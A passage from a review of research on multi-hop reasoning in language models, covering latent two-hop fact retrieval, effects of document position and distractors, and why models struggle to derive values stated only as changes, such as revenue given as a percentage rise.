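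A network can also do this without a loop. Venuto and Venuto used a standard eight-layer network and changed only the training data. They showed the network each individual fact a second time, with a placeholder token that moved the fact to the position of the second hop in a two-hop question. Accuracy on questions made from isolated facts rose from near zero to perfect. This worked only if practised facts also appeared in the new format and the training data still included the two-hop questions. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format links the isolated facts to the method the network has already learned for practised ones.

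It is unclear how well this fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation. The repositioned facts are still ordinary tokens, so the lower layers could look them up immediately and leave the upper layers with as little to learn as before. Venuto and Venuto report only accuracy, not what the upper layers did. They also used just 200 entities in their main experiments, and web text doesn't contain placeholders. The result does show that a standard transformer can do the second hop for isolated facts, so a basic limit of the architecture is unlikely to explain the failure.

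### Answers that appear before the bridge

All these accounts assume that a model finds the bridge before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute this as a general rule in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J, a model from 2021, and to Llama 3 8B, using real-world questions with two to four hops. They looked at questions that a model answered correctly and whose component facts it knew. The table shows the average layer at which each item first became readable.

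| Model and question | First bridge, at the first entity | Final answer, at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge appeared before the answer, as expected. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared in Llama 3 more than a layer before the first bridge, which is impossible if the model can reach the answer only through the bridges. GPT-J did not show this reversal, though it answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly. At the last position, the final answer to four-hop questions became readable first in both models, followed by the third bridge, the second and the first.

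Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers retrieve many loosely related facts at once, at several positions in the text, and that attention in the upper layers then selects the relevant one. The facts retrieved at the end of the question may include the answer itself, prompted by the question's wording. They compare this to an intuition. In their account, a model that has learned every fact can still fail because the question didn't trigger retrieval of enough of the later facts, or the upper layers didn't select the right one.

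But an early guess isn't necessarily latent reasoning. If a question ends by asking for a continent, only a few answers are possible, and "Europe" may be readable in layer 4 before the model works anything out. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from part of the wording, whereas Liu and colleagues chose questions based on whether the model knew the facts. Patchscopes readings from such low layers are also noisy, although the reversal in Llama 3 remained after Liu and colleagues filtered the readings.

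They also tested whether the early guess affects the answer, by corrupting vectors in the lower layers. In GPT-J, corrupting them at the end of the question did more damage than corrupting them at the first entity. In Llama 3, the stronger model, the end of the question mattered much less, so the early guess may be mostly a by-product in better models. The paper gives good reason not to assume that each hop has its own block of layers, but the account of two-hop questions still largely holds.

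### Competing chains in the prompt

When the facts are in the prompt, the network has to pick out the right ones instead of finding them in its own layers. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, gave Llama 2 7B pairs of statements with invented names. For example, one statement placed species A in genus B, and the other placed genus B in family C. The model then had to complete a sentence about A's family. It did well with one pair in the prompt, but adding a second pair about other species halved the probability of the correct answer. With K pairs, the model gave each of the K families a probability of about 1/K, as if it had recognised which names were families and then guessed. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also failed when the prompt contained distracting pairs.

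To see how such guessing could arise, the researchers trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on prompts containing five chains. Each chain consists of two pairs, A-B and B-C, and pairs from different chains can be mixed together. The prompt ends with the A of one chain, and the network has to output that chain's C. The network went through two stages during training.

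The first layer copies the first item of each pair to the position of the second. The position of B then also holds A, and the position of C also holds B. This layer works the same way in both stages.

After about 400 training steps, the network effectively gave each name a positive score for being the second item of a pair and a negative score for being the first. B occurred in both roles, so its scores cancelled out. C and the ends of the other four chains occurred only as second items, so they all kept their positive scores. The network could not distinguish among these five names, so its answer was a guess that was right 20 percent of the time.

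After about 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly towards 100 percent. The second layer had learned to start from A, find the position whose note contains "A", and copy the name there, which is B. The third layer uses B in the same way to find C. This method needs one layer for the notes and one for each hop, and it works with any number of competing chains.

Guo and colleagues reasoned that if Llama 2 was stuck at the guessing stage, a little training on prompts with one competing chain should also help it with several. After they fine-tuned it on 1,000 such prompts, it gave the right answer a high probability with as many as five chains. This fits the prediction well, but it concerns only the model's answers, and a model with 32 layers may have reached them in some other way.

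The guessing seems to conflict with ImplicitHop, in which Detkov and colleagues found at least 94 percent accuracy up to three hops despite 16 competing chains. The models are a more likely reason for the difference than easier distractors, since in both tests the competing chains use the same relations as the correct one. Guo and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters straight after pretraining. Allen-Zhu also tested models straight after pretraining, and they did little better than guess Bob's birth year. The models in ImplicitHop, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, are far larger and have had much more training after pretraining. If 1,000 short examples are enough to move Llama 2 from guessing to following the chain, ordinary later training could easily have done the same for them. Nobody seems to have run the same test on both groups of models, so this is still an inference.

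Guo and colleagues' method would need only seven layers for six hops, and these models have many more, so it doesn't explain why they get worse at longer chains. They may use a less tidy method, or one that only some of their layers can carry out.

### Which explanations could apply to a derived number?

None of these studies examines a model's internal computation while it derives a figure like X's 2024 revenue from a document, but some of their explanations fit what the task requires better than others.

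The method that Guo and colleagues found can't be enough by itself, because it copies a name from one place in the prompt to another, and 100 million appears nowhere in the revenue documents. It could help the model find "120 million" and "up 20 percent" among figures for other firms and years, where a model that was still guessing might pick the wrong firm's figure. The network then has to calculate 100 million from those two figures. The early guesses that Liu and colleagues describe don't help much here either, because the model has no association between an invented firm and "2 million".

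Lateness could apply in a modified form. After the layers that produce the 100, the model needs layers that can subtract 98 from it, rather than layers that can find a stored fact about X. If the division isn't finished until near the end of the network, there may be no layers left to do the subtraction.

The mismatch that Zhang and colleagues found seems at least as plausible an explanation. Most subtraction in a model's training data has both numbers written out. In the revenue question, one of the numbers exists only as a vector in the middle of the network, and the layers that subtract may never have learned to use it in that form. Writing "100" down would solve both problems, because the number would then enter at the first layer as an ordinary token.

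The wrong answers could help distinguish these cases. An answer of 22 million suggests that the model skipped the division and subtracted 98 from 120. An answer of 100 million would suggest that the model found the bridge but gave it as the final answer, like answering "Maria" when asked for the spouse of Mozart's mother.

The closest test is an arithmetic experiment by Yu and colleagues, who trained small networks on sums of two and three numbers below 100. In 34 + 25 + 17, the running total of 59 is an unwritten intermediate value. A one-layer network reached 84 percent accuracy, a two-layer network 93 percent, and a one-layer network with back attention 94 percent. In an early Llama model with 7 billion parameters, training an added back-attention component raised accuracy on three-number sums from 67 to 93 percent. So a second pass helps with numbers too. But the prompt includes every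 number and operation, and a network can add three numbers column by column without computing the 59. The researchers didn't check whether their networks computed it.

Researchers could use existing methods to test the revenue question directly on an open model. The sentence "Revenue was 150 million in 2025, up 50 percent" also implies revenue of 100 million for 2024. They could take the model's vectors for that sentence and insert them, layer by layer, into a run on the original documents. If the model forms a general representation of 100 million, the answer should stay at 2 million when they insert the vectors from the right layer. If it only carries the stated figures forward, the mistaken answer of 22 million should become 52 million.

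## Do models fail to find the facts or to join them?

A model that answers the revenue question with 22 million has subtracted Y's 98 million from the wrong figure for X. It may have overlooked the words "up 20 percent" in document A, a failure of recognition, or noticed them and not done the division, a failure of joining.

Telling a model which documents contain the evidence can help distinguish the two explanations. The model should then answer most questions correctly if its problem was overlooking facts, but improve little if it had already found them and couldn't join them. Changing the order of the documents is a similar test. It should affect accuracy a lot if the model overlooks facts in some parts of its input, and much less if it finds all the facts but fails to combine them.

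### Where the documents are in the input

The earlier work on position put the answer in a single document. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages and moved the one containing the answer. Accuracy was usually highest when that passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20 percent, and in the worst positions it was lower than with no documents.

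Newer models largely no longer show this position bias when finding a single stated fact. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, with 20 documents and reasoning switched off. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model.

Position can still matter when the model has to reason. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that current open models did worse on maths problems in the middle of a long input than on the same problems at the end. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token input brought all nine models within four points (two of the 50 problems per condition) of their end-position scores. At 64,000 tokens, the extra copy fully restored accuracy for only two of the four models that had dropped.

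A two-hop question has two gold documents, the ones needed to answer it, and either can be placed where the model is likely to miss it. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang and colleagues gave models 18 documents, two of them gold, and divided the positions into three zones of six. The table shows exact-match accuracy for two of their models on 1,246 MuSiQue questions. In the "named" columns, the prompt also told the model which two documents held the answer.

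| Position of the gold documents | Ministral-8B | Ministral-8B, named | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the beginning | 29.7% | 31.4% | 35.7% | 40.7% |
| Both in the middle | 18.7% | 26.5% | 28.2% | 37.6% |
| Both at the end | 15.0% | 22.9% | 27.6% | 35.2% |
| One at the beginning, one in the middle | 21.5% | 27.6% | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| No other documents | 37.4% | – | 41.6% | – |

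Zhang and colleagues call the pattern in the fourth row the "weakest link effect", because accuracy with split documents falls towards the level of the worse position. But some of this drop would happen in any task that needs both documents. Suppose a model finds a document at the beginning with probability $b$ and one in the middle with probability $m$, and answers correctly with probability $j$ once it has found both. Its accuracy is then $jb^2$ with both at the beginning, $jm^2$ with both in the middle and $jbm$ with one in each. The accuracy with split documents is therefore the square root of the product of the other two, which for Ministral-8B is $\sqrt{29.7 \times 18.7} \approx 23.6$ percent. If only the worse-placed document counted, accuracy would be 18.7 percent. The measured 21.5 percent is about halfway between these predictions, and Qwen2.5-14B's result is also about halfway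 between its own two. So the worse-placed document matters more than the first calculation assumes, but it doesn't decide the result alone.

### Does the distance between the documents matter?

*Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (Baker, Raut and colleagues, 2024) tested older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo on multi-hop questions. Accuracy was generally higher when the documents with the evidence were next to each other than when distractors separated them. *DocScope* (2026), a test on long documents, also reports that accuracy dropped substantially when the evidence pages were further apart.

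Zhang and colleagues dispute that distance is the cause. Moving the second gold document by up to four places within a zone typically changed accuracy by three points or less. Qwen2.5-14B also did slightly better with the documents at the beginning and end (29.1 percent) than in the middle and at the end (27.7 percent), although the first pair is further apart. The findings may be compatible, because spreading documents out makes it more likely that at least one is in a bad position.

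The division into three zones is too simple, however. The appendix to the same paper includes inference questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, like the one about Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather. With the gold documents in the first two positions, Qwen2.5-14B answered 36.6 percent of these correctly. With the second document moved to sixth place, still in the beginning zone, it answered 25.0 percent. Distance alone can't explain such drops, because accuracy also fell from 25.5 to 11.6 percent when both documents moved five places later but stayed six places apart. For these questions, placing gold documents at the very start seems to help a lot.

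### What naming the documents shows

The hint in the "named" columns stated that the answer was in, say, Documents 4 and 11, and instructed the model to use mainly those two. It raised accuracy on MuSiQue by up to 11.5 points when both documents were at the end, the figure Zhang and colleagues emphasise, and by up to 12.1 points when both were in the middle. The gains were smaller at the beginning, between 1.7 and 7.3 points. The recognition explanation predicts this, since the models were already finding more of the evidence there.

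Zhang and colleagues conclude that the drops come largely from recognition. They note that the hint also narrows the search from 18 documents to two, which may make joining the facts easier as well, so they treat the gain as an upper limit on how much recognition contributes.

With both gold documents in the middle (the last row of the table), Ministral-8B scored 18.7 percent without the hint, 26.5 percent with it, and 37.4 percent when the other 16 documents were removed. Naming the gold documents therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the other documents. For Qwen2.5-14B, it recovered about 70 percent. The models probably weren't ignoring the hint, because when it named the wrong documents, the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell from 38 to 19 percent on questions with both gold documents at the beginning.

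Even with only the gold documents, no model without written reasoning scored above 42.5 percent. Much of the shortfall may come from the scoring and the questions rather than from a failure to join facts. Exact match marks an answer wrong if it is a full sentence instead of a name, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that softer scoring would add 8 to 15 points. In tests by Yun and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored only 59.1 on exact match with MuSiQue's gold paragraphs.

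Researchers first measured the compositionality gap on facts stored in the models, with no documents in the prompt, so the models had no document to overlook. The paper therefore overstates its case when it suggests that the gap is often a failure to allocate attention rather than a failure of reasoning.

NeoQA, the other test in the paper, is closer to the revenue question. One of its questions is how much time passed between the "inferred start" of an app's testing phase and the release of a report. One article announces the app on 15 November 2024 after six months of testing, and another dates the report to 12 August 2025. The start date, 15 May 2024, is an unstated value that the model has to derive before it can calculate the interval of one year, two months and 28 days.

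The hint helped much less on NeoQA. Qwen2.5-7B scored 69 percent with only the gold documents and between 51 and 53 percent with all 18, and naming the gold documents added between 0.5 and 4 points. The distractors came from the same fictional story, so they presumably contained many similar names and dates. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with articles from other stories, the score rose to between 58 and 62 percent. Similar distractors can evidently lower scores even when the prompt names the documents to use. The revenue question has distractors of this kind, such as X's report for 2022. But the paper gives no separate score for NeoQA questions with an unstated value, and the questions are multiple choice, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models can derive one.

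### Length as a separate cause

A long input can also lower a model's accuracy when the model has found all the facts it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put essays between a problem and its question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the evidence and the question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24 percent.

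Du and colleagues tested reciting and solving separately, but reciting a fact in one run doesn't prove that the model uses it in another. Their stronger evidence comes from a test in which they blocked the model's attention to everything except the problem and the question, so irrelevant text could not confuse it. Llama's accuracy on school maths problems still fell from 86 to 67 percent when 30,000 blocked tokens separated the problem from the question.

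One of their examples looks much like the failure with unstated values. In the problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 blank spaces before the question, a model wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer. It had found both facts and derived the missing value, but failed to use it.

Larger models were less affected by blank filler. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 could still add three numbers from a list of 50 without error when 30,000 blank tokens preceded the question. More recent results also suggest that strong models can reliably join stated facts when the input is short. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) hid two related facts among unrelated sentences and counted an answer as correct only if the model also cited the lines that supported it. Every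 frontier model they tested scored at least 98 percent when the input was 10,000 characters long, or about 2,000 tokens. In some of their other two-fact tests, models cited only part of the evidence, so a right answer didn't always show that the model had used both facts.

### When the right passage seems to lack the fact

The experiments so far gave the model the gold documents. In practice, a search system may not find them, and Banerjee and colleagues report that search finds some of the needed passages much more often than it finds all of them. Mo and colleagues examined retrieval one hop at a time. Their system uses GPT-4.1 mini to break each MuSiQue question into steps and searches for three passages at every step. A second copy of GPT-4.1 mini then judges whether the passages collected so far can answer that step.

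Of 6,401 hops, 30.7 percent lacked the gold passage. Another 27.3 percent had the passage, but the judge decided that the needed fact wasn't there. The remaining 42 percent had both. Mo and colleagues call the second group "extraction failures", which is misleading because it suggests that the answering model overlooked a fact, whereas the judge decided that the fact was absent.

Better searching helped only when passages were missing. Accuracy on the whole test rose from 51.9 to 55.6 percent when the system retrieved three extra passages at the hops that a small classifier had flagged as lacking a fact. It rose from 51.8 to 60.3 percent with *reranking*, in which the system fetches 20 candidates and a second model picks the best three. When passages were missing, the extra passages raised accuracy by 8.6 points and reranking raised it by 25.3. Accuracy hardly changed for passages that the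 judge had found lacking. On three-hop questions, adding passages at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

Some of the facts the judge recorded as absent may only have been implied. Its instructions were to accept a fact that was implied or needed "minor inference", but it could do so only if it made the inference itself. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model of the kind that Itai and colleagues describe as weak at such inference. If it misses an inference, it reports the fact as missing, and the failure is attributed to the passage instead of the model being tested. People who checked 200 of its verdicts disagreed with 16, and in 12 of those the judge had rejected passages that they found sufficient.

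Other signs also suggest that 27.3 percent is too high. It amounts to 39 percent of the hops for which the system had the gold passage. If the gold passages really lacked those facts, they would fully support only about 37 percent of two-hop questions (0.61 × 0.61), yet human readers scored 78 on MuSiQue. A stricter count in the same paper, which matches each gold passage to its own hop, gives 598 extraction failures, or 9 percent of all hops.

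To defend their reading, Mo and colleagues searched the whole collection. For 97.7 percent of the extraction failures on MuSiQue, they found no passage that stated the needed fact, even among those that contained the answer. But the answer to every hop in MuSiQue appears in its gold paragraph, so the dispute must often be about whether the paragraph connects the answer to the question. For example, a paragraph headed "Turn Me On" describes a single by Norah Jones and lists John D. Loudermilk under "Songwriter(s)". No sentence states that he wrote the song, but most readers would conclude that he did. The number of failures like this is unknown. None of them is likely to involve a derived figure like X's 2024 revenue, because MuSiQue excludes unstated values.

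The paper gives only limited evidence of failures to join facts. The classifier flagged no hop for 556 questions, yet the system still got 31 percent of them wrong. If the facts were all there, the model must have misread them or failed to combine them. But the classifier agrees with the judge only 79 percent of the time, so some facts were probably missing.

### Can a model recognise both facts and derive nothing?

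These results seem to conflict with the report by Itai and colleagues that some models recognised both facts about a company but did not infer its 2024 rank. If models fail mainly because they don't recognise the facts, such cases should be rare.

In the ranking test, a small model could have missed one of the shuffled passages. But if it wrote out both the 2025 rank and the change since 2024, as it presumably did, it had found both facts. By the time it reached its conclusion, they were also close together at the end of its input, where their position should cause the least difficulty. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that refuses first and quotes the facts afterwards, as one did in the question about GreenWave's grant, because the quotation doesn't show whether the model had found them before it refused.

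The studies also used different kinds of questions. MuSiQue's questions don't require a model to derive values, so it has little left to do once it has found the right paragraphs. It's therefore not surprising that finding them is the main difficulty, and those results can't show that deriving an unstated value is easy.

Recognizing a relevant fact is also harder to separate from joining it to others when the value is unstated. A model searching for X's 2024 revenue may pass over a sentence about 2025 unless it has already inferred that the sentence implies the 2024 figure. Naming document A would therefore tell the model where to look and also suggest that the document can be used to work out the answer. If accuracy then rose, we couldn't tell whether the model had been overlooking the sentence or had processed it without recognizing its use.

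### A diagnostic test

A better test asks the same question under several conditions. For the revenue question, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Give the model all the documents and ask for each fact separately: X's 2025 revenue and its growth that year, then Y's 2024 revenue.
2. Give it only documents A and B and ask the original question.
3. Keep only those two documents, but replace "up 20 percent on the year" with "up from 100 million in 2024". The sentence now states the value, and 120 million is still there as a tempting wrong figure.
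4. Put the distractors back, once with the stated value and once with the original wording.

The five models, their questions and all the figures in the table are invented. Each model answers 100 questions of this form, and the table shows the percentage it gets right. In the first column, an answer counts as correct only if the model gets both facts right.

| Model | Facts asked separately | Stated value, two documents | Stated value, all documents | Change only, two documents | Change only, all documents |
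|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 97 | 58 | 95 | 55 |
| Q | 97 | 97 | 58 | 95 | 55 |
| R | 97 | 96 | 94 | 57 | 55 |
| S | 97 | 96 | 94 | 93 | 55 |
| T | 97 | 60 | 58 | 57 | 55 |

An ordinary benchmark would report only the last column, where all five models look the same.

Model P has a recognition problem. It does well with two documents, but it can't reliably find even one fact at a time among many documents. Model Q can find each fact when asked for it directly, but it fails when a question needs both. The incomplete citations that Banerjee and colleagues describe and the effect of length could both be mild forms of this.

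Model R matches the description by Itai and colleagues. It can find the facts and compare stated values, but it often fails when it has to derive a value, even when it has no other text to read.

Model S can derive the value when there are only two documents, and it handles the distractors when the value is stated. It fails only when it has to derive the value with distractors present. This is probably because it doesn't identify a sentence about 2025 as relevant to a question about 2024, so it uses another document or reports that the information is missing. A hint naming the two documents would probably help P, Q and S, so a study that used only the hint would attribute all three models' failures to recognition.

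Model T can't reliably subtract one revenue figure from another. Its errors have nothing to do with unstated values.

Removing the distractors also shortens the input, so a model like Q might be failing because of the input's length rather than the distractors. An extra condition that replaces the distractors with unrelated text of the same length would show which is the cause. The test should also vary the position of the gold documents, because a model might do well when they are at the beginning but badly when they are in the middle.

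The comparison needs at least about 100 questions. With 55 right out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 45 to 64 percent, so small differences between conditions could easily be due to chance. Asking the same questions in every condition helps, because the researcher can then count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of test to check whether their hint made a real difference.

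If the researcher chooses the numbers so that each mistake gives a different result, a wrong answer also shows which mistake the model made. For example, if X's report for 2022 gives revenue of 90 million, a model that uses that distractor will answer minus 8 million instead of 22 million. The researcher needs to count refusals separately, since a model may refuse because it missed the sentence or because it read the sentence and took the 2024 figure to be unavailable.

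Finally, the researcher should run every condition twice, once letting the model write out its steps and once requiring an immediate answer. A model could behave like S when it writes its steps and like R when it can't.

The published results fill only part of such a table. Zhang and colleagues compare results for two documents and for 18, but nearly all their evidence concerns stated values. Itai and colleagues use a ranking question, which belongs in the last column, and they report no results for the other four columns.

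## Why is a figure given only as a change harder to use than a stated one?

Combined with the later year's revenue, "up 20 percent on the year" determines X's 2024 revenue as firmly as a direct statement would, apart from rounding. It is harder to use because the reader has to reverse the firm's calculation. The firm worked out the growth from both years' figures, and the reader must work back from the growth and the later figure to the earlier one.

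### The algebra of changes

If $V_0$ is the earlier value and $V_1$ the later one, the rules for working back are short:

| What the text gives | How the values are related | Earlier value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An absolute change $d$ | $V_1 = V_0 + d$ | $V_1 - d$ | 120 million, up 20 million: 100 million |
| A percentage change $p$ | $V_1 = V_0(1 + p/100)$ | $V_1 / (1 + p/100)$ | 120 million, up 20 percent: 100 million |
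| A multiple $m$ | $V_1 = mV_0$ | $V_1 / m$ | 120 million, three times the earlier figure: 40 million |
| A climb of $k$ places in a ranking | $V_1 = V_0 - k$ | $V_1 + k$ | 2nd, up one place: 3rd |

If the figure fell, $d$, $p$ or $k$ is negative. For example, if revenue is 120 million after a 20 percent drop, it was 120 / 0.8 = 150 million the year before.

A percentage change refers to the earlier value, and this is the easiest rule to break. Growth of 20 percent added 20 million to X's 100 million. Taking 20 percent off 120 million removes 24 million and leaves 96 million, which is too low. With the percentage as a fraction $q$, the mistaken calculation gives

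$$V_1(1 - q) = V_0(1 + q)(1 - q) = V_0(1 - q^2)$$

so the result is too low by a share of $q^2$. That is 25 percent after growth of 50 percent and 4 percent after growth of 20 percent, but only 0.25 percent after growth of 5 percent. A test that uses small changes and accepts rounded answers will miss this mistake entirely.

Rankings can cause a different error, because a firm's number falls when it improves. A reader who takes "up" to mean a higher number will find the earlier rank by subtracting the climb from the later rank instead of adding it. Some models may have done this in LIT-RAGBench's ranking question.

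A rise of 4 percentage points is different from a rise of 4 percent. If a firm's market share is 24 percent, up 4 percentage points, it was 20 percent before. If it is up 4 percent, it was 24 / 1.04, or about 23.1 percent. Multiples can be ambiguous even to a careful reader, since "2.5 times more expensive" could mean 2.5 or 3.5 times the price.

Rounding also limits how precise a derived value can be. "Up 20 percent" could mean anything from 19.5 to 20.5 percent, which puts X's 2024 revenue between 99.6 and 100.4 million even if the 120 million is exact.

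### What each mistake leaves behind

The correct answer to the revenue question is 2 million. A model that takes 20 percent off 120 million gets 96 - 98 = -2 million, and one that uses X's 2025 revenue gets 120 - 98 = 22 million. The first mistake changes which firm appears larger, so even a question that asked only which firm was larger would detect it, but that question would not detect the second.

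These traces are not quite as clean as they look. A model that works out X's revenue correctly but subtracts in the wrong order also answers -2. And a model that misreads "20 percent" as "20 million" gets 120 - 20 = 100, and so arrives at the right answer. That coincidence occurs whenever the earlier value is exactly 100, which makes round numbers a poor choice for a test. Different figures remove both problems:

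| What the model does | X: 120 million, up 20%; Y: 98 million | X: 180 million, up 20%; Y: 148 million |
|---|---|---|
| Divides by 1.2, then subtracts Y's revenue | **2** | **2** |
| Takes 20 percent off the 2025 figure | -2 | -4 |
| Uses the 2025 figure unchanged | 22 | 32 |
| Multiplies by 1.2 instead of dividing | 46 | 68 |
| Treats 20 percent as 20 million | 2 | 12 |
| Divides correctly but subtracts in the wrong order | -2 | -2 |

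### When a keyword suggests the wrong operation

The word "up" suggests addition, but finding the earlier revenue requires subtraction. People find this kind of mismatch hard. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?* (Opedal et al., 2024) gives an example in which Alice has 5 apples and the reader must work out how many Bob has. "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" is a *consistent* statement, because "fewer" suggests the subtraction needed. "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" means the same thing but is *inconsistent*, because "more" suggests addition.

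Studies by Nesher and Teubal in 1975 and Stern in 1993 found that children do worse on inconsistent problems. Adults also do worse on them. Lewis and Mayer proposed in 1987 that the reader must first rearrange the sentence into the consistent form, and that this extra step makes errors more likely. Hegarty and colleagues found in 1995 that unsuccessful solvers often calculate directly from surface features of the text, whereas successful ones are more likely to build a mental model of the situation.

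To test language models, Opedal and colleagues used a program to generate 500 pairs of new problems that differed only in the wording of one comparison. They tried most models both with and without written reasoning. All scored lower on the inconsistent version, and the difference was statistically significant in 20 of 23 comparisons. Some of the results, in percent correct:

| Model | Immediate answer: consistent / inconsistent | Written reasoning: consistent / inconsistent |
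|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.4 / 14.8 | 82.8 / 61.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 23.4 / 21.8 | 85.4 / 71.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.2 / 22.8 | 89.2 / 87.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 90.4 / 72.4 |

The researchers point out that written reasoning improved accuracy but often widened the gap. This is probably partly because the answers given without written reasoning were so poor that inconsistent wording could hardly make them worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception, and its gap almost disappeared when it wrote out its steps. Oddly, the stronger GPT-4 Turbo had an 18-point gap in the same condition, which the paper doesn't explain.

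GPT-4 Turbo scored 99.6 percent on one-step problems with three-digit numbers, whether or not the calculation involved carrying a digit, so calculation itself was not the obstacle. Those problems seem to have mixed consistent and inconsistent wording. If so, the model could handle inconsistent wording in a one-step problem but had trouble with it in a longer one.

Opedal and colleagues think the most plausible cause is that the people who wrote the training data mostly used consistent wording. In three public collections of word problems, they counted 15 consistent comparisons and 3 inconsistent ones, which fits their explanation, though the sample is tiny. They also noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo, when asked only to correct a problem's grammar, sometimes rewrote an inconsistent comparison as a consistent one.

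### Recovering a missing number

A problem can also require working backwards without inconsistent wording. In *Fill in the Blank*, Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) replaced a number in a school maths problem with a blank, gave the model the final answer, and asked for the missing number. This is closer to the revenue sentence, where the reader knows the revenue after the growth and needs the revenue before it.

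GPT-4 solved 92.8 percent of the original problems in GSM8K, a widely used collection, but recovered the missing number in 38.6 percent of the altered ones. On two other collections, its accuracy fell from 90.5 to 43.9 percent and from 97.8 to 54.8 percent. The models were given eight worked examples with written reasoning, so these failures did not come from having to reason without writing out the steps.

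However, the form of the question caused much of the difficulty. The altered problem still ended with its original question, even though the model had already been given the answer. When Deb and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each problem with an "x" in place of the blank and a direct request for x, its accuracy rose from 10.8 to 36.1 percent on GSM8K and from 14.5 to 71.7 percent on the easiest collection. Combining several methods raised the GSM8K figure to 65.3 percent, higher than the model's ordinary score on the original problems.

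Checking a proposed number was easier than finding one. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the correct number 76 percent of the time and rejected a wrong one 93 percent of the time, although the wrong numbers were fairly easy to reject because they were two to ten times too large. For the revenue question, the equivalent check is to multiply a proposed 2024 figure by 1.2 and see whether the result is 120 million. A proposal of 96 million gives 115.2 million, so it is wrong.

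The researchers also read 50 problems that their strongest method had failed on. In ten of them, the missing number could be worked out from the rest of the problem without the final answer. In one, a mother dresses three quarters of her octuplets in purple, and the share she dresses in blue is left blank. The missing share, one quarter, is an unstated value in the sense used here, and the model did not supply it.

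### Newer models and reversed problems

The models in those two studies date from 2023 or earlier. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with 20 newer open models and got much more mixed results. It also hid a number and supplied the original answer, but then used Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite the problem so that it naturally asked for the hidden number. The table compares the two studies on GSM8K.

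| Study | Model | Original problems | Reversed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deb and colleagues | GPT-4 | 92.8% | 38.6% |
| Deb and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 37.0% | 6.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | 57.4% | 42.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 86.5% | 81.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 32B | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3 32B | 84.1% | 84.7% |

Fifteen of the 20 models did worse on the reversed GSM8K problems, but only five lost more than five points, and all three Gemma models improved. Better models and clearer questions each explain some of the difference from the earlier study. The comparison may also make the models look better than they are, because the researchers kept a reversed problem only if Gemini 3 Flash could solve it.

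Occasionally a model returned the original answer when the question now asked for something else, a mistake that Zhao and colleagues call *answer anchoring*. In one case, a model correctly calculated -1, decided that the number of feet could not be negative, and changed its calculation to reach the original answer of 20. Across all models, answer anchoring occurred in 1.4 percent of responses to the rewritten GSM8K problems. When the researchers skipped the rewriting step, problems often contained two questions, and the rate was 5.7 percent. An awkward question therefore makes the mistake more likely, but the mistake is too rare to explain a large drop.

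Reversal lowered scores more on AgentCoMa, a collection that combines arithmetic with common sense. DeepSeek-R1 32B fell from 75.0 to 60.5 percent and Qwen3 32B from 74.9 to 61.9 percent, although reversal had almost no effect on either model on GSM8K. This matters for documents because a reader also has to understand the situation before choosing a calculation.

*Constructing Reverse Thinking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 171 maths problems that are easier to solve by working backwards. Small open models did poorly and often ran out of space before finishing. GPT-5 did better but still failed on some. The larger commercial models overlooked possible cases or constraints, or assumed things they had not checked, but made no obvious calculation errors. Some of the problems came from competitions and are far harder than dividing 120 by 1.2.

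Inversion alone is therefore unlikely to explain failures in recent models, at least when the question makes it clear that something needs to be worked out. The revenue question doesn't make that clear.

### ImpliRet: thousands of documents with unstated facts

Taghavi and colleagues built ImpliRet to test whether search systems and language models can use facts that a document only implies. In their two-bag example, the system must say which bag costs 1,600 dollars, but the document gives only the other bag's price and the 20 percent difference.

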